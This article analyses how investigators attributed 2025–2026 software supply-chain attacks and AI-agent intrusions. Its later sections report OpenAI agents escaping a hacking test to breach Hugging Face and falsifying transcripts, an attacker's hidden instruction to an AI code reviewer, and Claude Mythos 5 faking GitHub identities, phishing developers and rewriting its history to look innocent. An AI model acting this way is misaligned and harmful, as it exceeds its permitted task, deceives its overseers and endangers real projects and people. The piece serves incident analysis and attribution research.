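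The victims and the method of entry fit the attribution but are weaker evidence for it. Microsoft describes Sapphire Sleet as a group that contacts people on LinkedIn and sends them false meeting links, which is close to what happened to Mastra's employee, but many scammers use LinkedIn. Kirill Boychenko of Socket told The Hacker News he thought the Mastra attack looked much more like the Axios attack than like the work of another set of North Korean attackers, who typically pose as recruiters and give developers malicious coding tests. His comparison is more useful because it helps to choose between North Korean groups, but it can't rule out an imitator from elsewhere.

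Microsoft is probably right. It sees activity on a very large number of computers, including some where the attacker later installed the second program, and it waited for that evidence before naming anyone. Its analysts' evidence may well have justified "high confidence". The public evidence alone supports a weaker claim, perhaps "likely the same actor as Axios".

The group's history is also a small reason for caution. Microsoft says that Sapphire Sleet overlaps with the group other firms call BlueNoroff, and somebody forged BlueNoroff's file header in the Olympic Destroyer attack. The group is well documented, so anyone who wants to blame North Korea could try to imitate it.

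The program mainly targeted cryptocurrency wallets. Likhith and Socket had both at first expected it to steal AI and cloud keys, since developers who use Mastra tend to have them. Likhith's test had blocked the connection that would have fetched the program. That was a good way to stop the attack, but it left only the choice of victim as evidence of the motive. The attacker could still have taken keys later, because the program accepted new commands.

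### Related attacks on other packages

Amazon announced on July 29 that it had connected four sets of package compromises, according to MeriTalk's *Amazon Links North Korea to Open Source Software Attacks*. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* says that analysts examining traces from the Axios attack found a link to a domain registered in 2025, which led them to a small attack on a package called typo-crypto in March 2025. They think this attack was a rehearsal. They also connected the September 2025 compromises of debug and chalk, two very widely used JavaScript packages.

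AWS links these attacks based on reused code, control-server data and shared methods, such as scripts that run after installation. Many attackers use such scripts, so the link depends mostly on the code and server data. AWS published a domain, an address and file hashes for typo-crypto, but not the code comparison. It attributes the campaigns to the group Microsoft calls Sapphire Sleet with only "medium confidence", although its title is worded more firmly. Its findings don't cover Mastra.

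The next attack was in another programming language, Rust. On August 20, somebody published a malicious version of a package called arrayref. *Supply chain attack on arrayref* (Goregaokar, 2026) describes how this version depended on another package, proc-macro1, which downloaded malware while a developer's program was being built. The attacker also withdrew several of arrayref's good versions, which pushed developers towards the malicious one.

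The Rust team received a report about the dependency from the security firm Nextron Systems at 07:15 UTC, the same minute the malicious version of arrayref appeared. Malicious versions of two more packages by the same maintainer followed about 20 minutes later.

| Rust package | Time online |
|---|---|
| arrayref | 86 minutes |
| internment | 90 minutes |
| append-only-vec | 107 minutes |

RustSec (2026) recorded 2,285 downloads of the malicious version of arrayref, less than a tenth of the package's downloads in that period, because most users' lockfiles specified an older version.

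Wiz's *Rust Supply Chain Attack on arrayref* lists four overlaps with the earlier attacks, and they are not equally good.

The malware sent its data to the path 49890878 on the server, and the Mastra malware had used the same number. The match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, but several firms had published the number in June, so a copycat could have known it.

One arrayref server also had a security certificate from the same issuer as a server that Wiz connects with Mastra. The issuer's name contains what looks like the automatically generated name of a Windows computer, which suggests that one person set up both servers. A hosting company could also have copied one Windows installation for many customers. Wiz could test that explanation by counting how many unrelated servers have the same issuer. Microsoft's published list for Mastra doesn't include the server that Wiz connects with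 it, so readers have to rely on Wiz for that connection.

One victim reported traffic to an address listed in Google's analysis of the Axios attack. If correct, this is the most direct link to that attack, but it depends on that one report. Finally, the attacks used the same range of addresses at Hostwinds. But the range covers 512 addresses, unrelated customers might rent any of them, and three of the addresses in Wiz's report fall outside it.

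Together these make a shared operator likely, since a copycat would have had to reproduce the number, the certificate and the choice of host. They don't independently confirm that Sapphire Sleet attacked Mastra, because Wiz takes that attribution from Microsoft.

| Attack | Date | Who linked it to North Korea | Stated strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| typo-crypto | March 2025 | AWS | Medium confidence |
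| debug and chalk | September 2025 | AWS | Medium confidence |
| Axios | March 2026 | Google, Microsoft and AWS | Medium confidence from AWS |
| Mastra | June 2026 | Microsoft | High confidence |
| arrayref | August 2026 | Wiz | "Significant overlap" |

Microsoft dates the Axios attack to April, but Makari's firm, Aikido, had already covered it in March, so April can't be right.

Wiz reported an overlap in infrastructure. A day later, with no change in the evidence, the summary of *Rust Supply Chain Attack Linked to North Korean Hackers* (Arghire, 2026) stated that North Korean hackers had compromised arrayref.

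### One key in three attacks

In March 2026, attackers tampered with Trivy after an automated agent had stolen its token. They then tampered with tools from the security company Checkmarx, and then with LiteLLM. In all three attacks, the malicious code encrypted the stolen data with the same RSA-4096 public key, packed it into an archive with the same name, and used some of the same servers.

RSA is a common method of public-key encryption, and 4096 is the key's length in bits. Each key is built from two secret prime numbers of about 617 digits. There are more than 10^600 primes of that size, so two people who generate keys properly will never end up with the same one. The match therefore means that somebody reused or copied the key.

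A thief would have had little reason to copy it, because they couldn't have read the stolen passwords. Someone trying only to frame TeamPCP could have copied it, but would have had to break into three well-defended projects and then give up everything the malware collected. The archive name adds very little evidence, since anyone can type it, but the servers add more because whoever controlled them received the data.

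The order of the attacks also supports this conclusion, independently of these traces. LiteLLM's pipeline ran Trivy, so the first attack, on Trivy, could have supplied the credentials for the last, on LiteLLM. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) quotes a description of the attacks as a cycle in which each poisoned tool gives the group access to the developers of the next.

The key is good evidence of one cluster, but it identifies whoever can read the stolen data, and that may not be the person who broke in. Austin Larsen of Google describes TeamPCP as "a peer community of individually-skilled actors" rather than a crew with one operator, so several members could have used the same key, or one member could have decrypted the data for everybody.

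In May, shared code became almost useless for identifying an attacker. Somebody published the source code of the group's self-spreading worm, and TeamPCP announced a contest with a $1,000 prize for the participant who used it to compromise the most popular packages. Since then, an attack with the worm could come from the group, a contestant or a stranger. The private key would still distinguish the group's attacks from the others, if the group kept it secret.

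News reports often wrongly blamed TeamPCP for the original worm, Shai-Hulud, which spread through more than 180 npm packages in September 2025. Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* quotes Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido, who sees "absolutely no indications" that TeamPCP was responsible. He says that TeamPCP cloned somebody else's worm and that nobody knows who made the first one.

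### Early guesses and the arrests

The group used the name TeamPCP in public, so nobody had to work it out. In February, Morag (2026) described it in *TeamPCP, An Emerging Force in the Cloud Native and Ransomware Landscape* as a group that broke into badly protected cloud systems to steal data, extort victims, deploy ransomware and mine cryptocurrency. Analysts therefore expected a financial motive before the attack on LiteLLM, and they seem to have been largely right.

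On March 28, after 48 hours without a new compromise, the security-monitoring site DShield announced in a headline that the campaign had entered a "monetization phase". Two quiet days were too little evidence of a change of plan. By May the group was breaking into software projects again, and it claimed that month to have reached at least 3,800 of GitHub's own repositories.

Eriksen thinks the members wanted attention and disruption as well as money. The group's self-described spokesperson told KrebsOnSecurity that he had earned about $20,000 in all and had never done it for money or fame, though someone in his position has good reasons to say this even if it is untrue.

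Google had traced some of the group's home and mobile internet connections to South Africa, and concluded that its main operator was there during at least some of the attacks. On August 26, police arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, in Western Australia. The arrests are compatible with Google's findings, because KrebsOnSecurity found that an account it attributes to the younger man had connected from South African addresses in 2025, and that its owner claimed to split his time between two countries. An internet address can show where somebody was on a particular day, but it's poor evidence of where they live, and in this case it didn't show whether a government was involved. Eriksen says TeamPCP is not a state actor.

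The arrests are harder to fit to the longest history proposed for the group. Oligo Security's *New Intelligence Links TeamPCP to ShadowRay 2.0* uses shared infrastructure and other traces to connect the group with activity going back to 2020, which analysts had followed under other names. The younger man would have been about 15 then. He could have started that young, but it seems at least as likely that the people behind the activity changed over the six years while some of the servers and tools stayed in use.

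The younger man faces eight charges and the older man six, and neither has been convicted. *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026) reports that police call both "principal participants" who received cryptocurrency for their roles. One of the younger man's charges concerns proceeds of crime worth at least $100,000. This is more than the $20,000 in the interview, although a person can handle money without keeping it.

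Even the police statements differ in places. In ramimac.me's transcript of the press conference, *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement* (2026), the FBI's representative calls the younger man the group's alleged leader. When a reporter asked the Australian commander to confirm this, he said only that both men were alleged members. He also described a "highly organised syndicate", unlike the loose community Larsen describes.

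The commander estimated that the malicious code had potentially compromised more than 1,000 organisations. According to the security firm CloudSEK, cited by KrebsOnSecurity, the LiteLLM attack alone collected secrets from over 2,500. The police figure is best read as a minimum, since officers were still examining the seized data and expected to find more victims. But the two figures may also measure different things, because an attacker can collect an organisation's key without using it to get in.

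### From a forum account to a person

KrebsOnSecurity says it had identified the younger man by June, about two months before his arrest. It relied mainly on records from companies that collect data leaked in old breaches, including email addresses, passwords and the IP addresses people had logged in from.

| Link | Evidence | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Several forum names belonged to one person | They advertised the same contact IDs for encrypted messages | Partners shared an account |
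| That person had a connection with Perth | An email address behind one name had also registered an older forum account, used almost entirely from Perth | The email account had changed hands |
| The Perth connection led to one household | A family's file server had used one of the same internet addresses for years | The internet company had reassigned the address |
| The household led to one member | An email address in his name shared a rare password with a few others, including one behind a crime-forum account from 2018 | A relative used the same password |

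The contact IDs work rather like the RSA key. This kind of messaging service derives each ID from a cryptographic key, so a person who advertises somebody else's ID can't read the replies.

The household is the least certain part of the trail, because reaching it takes several assumptions that must all be right. If the four links were independent and each had a 90 percent chance of being right, the whole trail would have a 0.9^4, or about 66 percent, chance of being right. That would be enough to keep investigating, but not to publish somebody's name.

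A separate clue made the case much stronger. In June 2025, somebody had used the man's real name to register on HackerOne, a site that pays people for reporting security flaws, with the username Deadcatx3. Morag and others later listed that name as one of TeamPCP's aliases. This clue doesn't depend on the household, the password or the internet address, and it would have been hard to stage. TeamPCP didn't become publicly known until late 2025, so anyone trying to frame him would have had to start months earlier.

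Readers can follow this reasoning but would find it hard to reproduce, because most of the records are in commercial databases. Those databases also hold the passwords and addresses of many people who have done nothing wrong. An investigator could expose a suspect's relative by tracing activity only as far as a household, or accuse the wrong person by relying on a shared password.

Identifying a member of the group also doesn't establish which attacks he took part in. The spokesperson, whom KrebsOnSecurity identifies as the younger man, told the site that he had stopped working for TeamPCP in March, just before the attack on LiteLLM. The RSA key links that attack to the others, but it can't show whether he took part.

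Police seized devices holding 100 terabytes of data from one address. If they found the matching private key there, and files showing that someone used it in March, that would connect the owner to the LiteLLM attack far more directly than any forum account. They may have trouble accessing the data, because one of the charges against the younger man is that he failed to comply with an order to hand over his device passwords.

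### How long each step took

| Step | Mastra | TeamPCP |
|---|---|---|
| What linked the incidents | Matching methods and hosting, then servers and a later-stage program | The RSA key, servers and stolen credentials |
| What named the group | Microsoft's records of earlier campaigns | The group's own public statements |
| Time from the attack to a group's name | Two days | Days at most |
| What led to a person | No person named | Leaked records and a profile from 2025 |
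| Time from the attack to a person's name | No person named | About three months |
| Time from the attack to an arrest | No arrest | Five months |

Analysts identified both groups quickly because both were already known. Microsoft could compare the Mastra attack with years of records, and TeamPCP had been advertising itself since the previous year. Two days would be far too short to identify a previously unknown group.

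Most of the remaining difference comes from how careless the operators were. TeamPCP's members talked about their victims in public, and at least one apparently kept the same email addresses, nicknames and passwords for years. The people behind the Mastra attack used new accounts at an anonymous email service, and no public report links those accounts to an individual.

Both cases started with information from private firms. The Australian and US investigations of TeamPCP began in April, after several security companies had reported the group. The Australian commander called the companies' information crucial. Police could then do what the companies couldn't, such as search a house.

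The commander also said that suspects of this importance are rarely found in Australia. Most are in countries where an arrest isn't possible, so the authorities use sanctions instead. A court in Perth can examine the evidence about TeamPCP, and the defence can challenge it. Microsoft's evidence about Sapphire Sleet is unlikely to get similar scrutiny unless the company publishes more of it or another firm checks the match against its own records.

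## When the intruder is an AI agent

The analysts investigating Mastra and TeamPCP could assume that a person had chosen the targets and wanted something from them. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so without anyone telling them to. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself and could soon describe it in some detail, but had little chance of guessing who was behind it.

### What Hugging Face knew on July 16

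The agents were inside Hugging Face's production systems from Saturday, July 11, to Monday, July 13. The company already used a language model to sort its security alarms, which connected several signals that together revealed a break-in. It then failed to alert the staff on call, according to TechTrenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*. Hugging Face has since changed its alarms so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day. Elastic calls the agents' path familiar and notes that its rules already check for such steps.

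Hugging Face's staff then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried hosted models, but the safeguards blocked their requests because a log full of attack commands looks much the same whether an investigator or an attacker submits it. So they ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download), on their own computers. It helped them rebuild the timeline, extract indicators and list the affected credentials within hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the credentials in the log from leaving the company.

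In a later account quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face says its staff recovered some of the agents' own logs from an outside server that the agents had used as a base. They matched these against the platform's records, which is better than relying on either alone. SANS, a security-training organisation, describes the logs as polluted with agents' monologues and test code that resembled serious malware. In its first account, Hugging Face refers to "decoy activity", which implies that somebody wanted to mislead the investigators, though some of it may just have been left over from the test.

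On July 16, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent system had run the whole campaign, apparently using software built for security research. This was roughly correct, but the company didn't know which model the agents used. It suggested either a hosted model that somebody had tricked into ignoring its safeguards or an unrestricted open-weight model. In fact, an unreleased OpenAI research model did most of the work and GPT-5.6 Sol did some, both running with reduced safeguards. An analyst who had carefully weighed the two suggestions would still have been wrong, because analysts can only compare the odds of explanations that somebody has thought of.

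### How OpenAI found its own agents

The agents had escaped from an isolated test environment by exploiting flaws in a service the environment depended on. OpenAI's technical report shows that its staff had several chances to notice that something was wrong.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | An alarm leads OpenAI's staff to agents probing its network during ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and the staff on call let the test continue |
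| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI finds signs of a break-in on its package server and takes the server offline |
| July 7 | Tests of hacking ability resume |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an unknown agent |
| July 17 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its data |
| July 19 | An alarm about unusual account activity leads OpenAI back to ExploitGym |
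| July 20 | The two companies compare evidence |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its models' involvement |

OpenAI says its current monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The alarm in June did reach people, but they decided not to stop the test. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, which seems at least as important as the extra monitoring.

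On July 20, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside storage account that the agents had used. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials, and learned that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion. Hugging Face also reported that its own investigation had turned up the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server.

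The credentials were fairly weak evidence on their own. The agents had found some Hugging Face users' credentials on public web pages and had left others in public repositories, so another thief could have had them. The storage account was also weak evidence because its password or key had leaked. The server name was better evidence, since an unrelated intruder would have had little reason to use OpenAI's internal package server.

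Even the server's name could have misled an investigator. Investigators who find a company's server in an intrusion often assume that an attacker has hijacked it and that the owner is another victim. Here, intruders had taken control of the server, but they were the owner's own agents. OpenAI could determine this because it had the agents' transcripts.

Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by then, according to The Decoder. If OpenAI hadn't asked about the credentials, the investigators might have spent a long time looking for a criminal group or a government.

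### What 510 files revealed about their makers

The agents used public Hugging Face repositories to store their tools and some of the data they stole. HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) describes two of these repositories. The firm catalogued 544 files and retrieved 510, which the agents had uploaded within about eight and a half hours on July 11 and 12.

The quality of the tools varied widely. On the same day, the agents produced well-built encryption from standard libraries, a hand-assembled signature check and an eight-line credential stealer with almost no error handling. Analysts conventionally grade an intruder by the best tool they find. HiddenLayer argues that this doesn't work here, because analysts could infer nothing about the actor from the sophistication of one tool. An analyst might have suspected a beginner or a professional, depending on whether they had found only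 the eight-line program or only the encryption.

HiddenLayer also found that the same login method had been written at least three times, and that file names had been guessed one after another when a listing would have shown them. It described an actor with immense ability but limited memory, and named several agents working in parallel as one possible reason. A month later, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and OpenAI had given its reviewers access to the transcripts. The inconsistent style is likely explained by hundreds of agents writing tools, some good, some bad and some duplicated.

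HiddenLayer's conclusion needs a small qualification. A crude tool has never ruled out a skilled intruder, since skilled people also write quick scripts when those are enough. A good tool still shows the minimum an intruder can do. The main change is that it is now poor evidence of how skilled the person who started the agents is, or how many people were helping.

The study covers only one day of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours, and HiddenLayer couldn't read many of the encrypted files. HiddenLayer also acknowledges that examining the files can't independently prove where they came from. That uncertainty about their origin matters less than usual because OpenAI confirmed in its report that the agents passed commands and results through public Hugging Face datasets.

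### Hours, style, effort and motive

Unlike the Chinese officers charged in 2014, AI agents don't keep office hours. OpenAI's list of key events for July 9 runs from 3:30 a.m. to after 8 p.m. UTC, and the attack continued through Saturday until around midnight. The times when batches of agents start might still reveal a person's working hours, but only if the person starts them by hand.

Coding style is also less useful than it was for identifying operators. Unrelated operators may get similar code if they use the same model, and the agents run by a single operator may each write differently. An analyst who finds a close match in style may therefore have identified only the model that wrote both programs.

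Sustained effort used to be a sign that an attacker had substantial resources. People suspected a government behind Jia Tan partly because few others could fund such patient work. HiddenLayer estimates that a human team would normally have spread the work in its eight-hour sample over weeks or months, and it found a lot of repetition and failure that no human team could have sustained. Running hundreds of AI agents does require expensive computing, so a long campaign is still evidence that somebody could pay for that computing or steal access to it, but plenty of criminals could do either.

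The agents' motive looked different depending on which records an investigator had.

| Investigator | Main evidence | Conclusion about motive |
|---|---|---|
| HiddenLayer | Files from two repositories | The files alone can't establish it |
| Hugging Face | Agents' logs and its own records | The agents wanted the test's solutions |
| METR | About 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files | They mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored |

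One tool in HiddenLayer's files searched for the name of the test, which was a clue. But others searched stored backups and cloud inventories and tried to get into a database, which would also suit a spy or an extortionist. METR's explanation is the best supported, since its reviewers could read what the agents wrote while planning the attack. Still, the reviewers had to delegate much of the reading to AI tools they call "often-unreliable". They also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, so an investigator should check such records against something the agents couldn't change.

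### Traces that might identify an agent

Defenders probably can't identify an AI agent by looking for unusual attack techniques. Hugging Face thought a capable person could have found the same weaknesses, and SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes the intruder's speed and autonomy as the new elements. Other traces are more promising, though most could also be explained another way.

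| Trace | Why it suggests an agent | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds between steps | People can't type that fast | An ordinary script |
| Monologues in commands or logs | Models often explain their work as they go | Somebody pasted them in |
| The same tool written several times | Separate agents may not share a memory | Several people working separately |
| Use of decoy keys | Agents can't easily recognise them, according to SANS | A careless person or a key-testing program |
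| A profile that claims to be an AI | The account may be honest | Anybody can write one |
| Saved prompts and session records | They contain the agent's instructions and replies | Somebody staged them, which is hard if they have to match other companies' logs |

Speed is stronger evidence of an AI agent when the intruder also adapts. A script can carry out a hundred prepared steps in a minute, but it usually stops when something unexpected happens. Willison (2026) quotes Hugging Face on how quickly the agents replaced failed approaches with new ones. An intruder that repeatedly meets unfamiliar obstacles and tries a sensible alternative within a few seconds is most likely an agent.

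Prompts are the most useful trace because they can show whether a person asked for the attack. VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation* reports that the research firm OpenAnalysis recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions from a compromised server. The prompts showed a person directing agents in what looked like authorised security tests but were real break-ins at 14 or more companies. The commands alone might have looked much like those at Hugging Face.

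Model companies hold prompts too, but finding the relevant ones is difficult. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three cases in which its models had entered real companies' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts of tests with internet access. Those transcripts contained a fourth case, from January, which Anthropic discovered in August. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. If an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own computers, no model company has records to search.

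### The account called hackerbot-claw

On February 27 and 28, 2026, a GitHub account named hackerbot-claw attacked at least seven open-source projects. It targeted their automated pipelines, several of which ran strangers' code with the project's permissions. The worst damage was to Trivy, the security scanner that TeamPCP tampered with in March. The attacker stole a powerful token from the project, then used it to delete years of releases and publish a malicious extension for a code editor.

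The account's profile described an "autonomous security research agent" that used an Anthropic model. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, called the attacker an autonomous bot that "wasn't a human attacker working weekends". Two days later, Cohen (2026), in *Hackerbot-Claw*, concluded that a person had chosen the targets and used a language model to carry out the attacks. Cohen thought the account's claim to be autonomous was partly a cover story.

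Cohen's evidence for automation included an 11-second gap between copying a project and uploading the first change, though the attacker could have prepared that change in advance. The evidence for a person was mostly signs of judgement. The attacker chose well-known targets and, when an AI reviewer refused to follow a hidden instruction, tried a subtler version 12 minutes later. The attacker also began updating the account's public profile less often soon after the theft from Trivy.

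These were reasonable signs of a person in March, but they are weaker now. In July, without being told to, the agents that attacked Hugging Face assigned work to one another, and an agent in a British test rewrote its history to look innocent. Cohen also found that somebody had apparently started ten of the account's 69 profile updates by hand, in four sessions. That is better evidence of a person, although a program can send the same request.

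The sessions fell between 02:00 and 06:00 UTC and between 17:00 and 19:00 UTC. Cohen inferred from this, with low confidence, that the operator was in the Americas. But in Pakistan the same periods would be 7 to 11 a.m. and 10 p.m. to midnight, which is just as plausible for somebody with a day job. Four sessions are too few to choose between the two locations.

BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* describes a throwaway account of that name that attacked Trivy about five hours before hackerbot-claw's campaign began. About nine minutes after the account uploaded its code, data arrived at the address it used to collect stolen data. BoostSecurity thinks this was most likely the token, in which case the attacker had it more than a day before hackerbot-claw attacked Trivy. A Trivy maintainer who had studied the project's audit logs thought the two accounts were "likely the same attacker". If both judgements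 are right, hackerbot-claw, the account that called itself an AI, may have been a distraction from a theft that had already happened. However, outsiders can tell from the public record only that data arrived, not what it was, and they can't check the audit logs.

Another clue pointed to an innocent person. A malicious change to a project called akri carried the email address of one of its real contributors. Cohen thinks the attacker's program probably picked up the address from the settings of the machine it was running on. An agent or script could leave someone else's name this way without anyone planning a false flag.

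### A model posing as several contributors

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests what AI models can do. On July 28, its security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through the Tor network. According to the institute's *Incident Report* (2026), staff started reviewing the AI agent's activity within minutes. They found that the agent, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. They stopped all tests within an hour.

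The institute had deliberately allowed the model internet access and switched off its safeguards against cyberattacks. The model's task was to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. It researched the project's maintainers, then opened several GitHub accounts and used them to endorse its own code. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* also reports that it emailed developers under false names. When a GitHub user publicly pointed out the malware, the model edited its history, called the code an accident and timed further endorsements to look independent. A maintainer refused the change, and the institute found no evidence of real harm.

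The pressure campaign resembles the one that supported Jia Tan, but it took days instead of years. That made it easier to stop, because new accounts with no history of useful work deserve suspicion. An agent could perhaps do ordinary maintenance for months before proposing anything harmful, but the July case doesn't show whether one would keep pursuing its goal for that long.

An outside investigator would have had trouble attributing this attack. The accounts led to Tor, and they behaved like a dishonest person with several identities. Some agents also left accounts and instructions on GitHub, which agents in other test runs found and reused. An investigator could have mistaken this shared use for the work of a single agent with one plan, when it came from several agents run by the same operator.

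The institute also had the model's reasoning, but couldn't take it at face value. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Its stated belief that nobody was real is therefore weak evidence that the attack was an honest mistake.

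### Model, operator or developer

The operator runs an agent and decides what it can access, while the developer trains the model. Different parties held these roles in the three cases.

| Case | Operator | Developer | Did a person intend the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI | OpenAI | No sign of it |
| British test | UK AI Security Institute | Anthropic, and OpenAI in one run | No sign of it |
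| hackerbot-claw | Unknown | Anthropic, if the profile was accurate | Probably |

Blaming the model alone doesn't help much, because a court can't fine a model and sanctions won't deter it. But models behave differently in the same conditions. In the British test, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, or 3 percent. The other five models took none in 44 runs. These differences are probably not just chance, although the figures may exaggerate them because some agents reused what earlier ones had left behind. Such differences are a reason to hold developers responsible for what their training encourages. OpenAI, for example, found that training had sometimes rewarded its research model for tampering with systems outside its task.

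The operator usually has the most direct control. It decides whether an agent can reach the internet and which safeguards to switch off, and it can stop the agent when an alarm goes off. It also sets the task. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. The British institute accepts that its choices partly enabled what happened. It had also misconfigured some tasks, which led the agent to believe there was no permitted solution. This doesn't fully excuse the model, which sometimes attacked even when it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

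Legal responsibility is less clear. Schneier asked why US prosecutors weren't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compared the case with the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that got out of control. One reader replied that prosecutors had proved intent in the Morris case, while OpenAI's conduct looked more like recklessness. In Britain, the Cabinet Office didn't immediately tell The Record whether anyone had contacted the police about possible offences under the Computer Misuse Act.

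Schneier also asked readers to imagine that the model had come from a Chinese company, and thought this would have caused an international crisis. Analysts might have found the company's server name in the evidence, correctly traced it to China and wrongly concluded that the government had ordered the attack. An analyst who suspects an agent should therefore report separately who ran it, whose model it used and what anyone had asked it to do. The analyst may have to leave the last blank until somebody produces the prompts.
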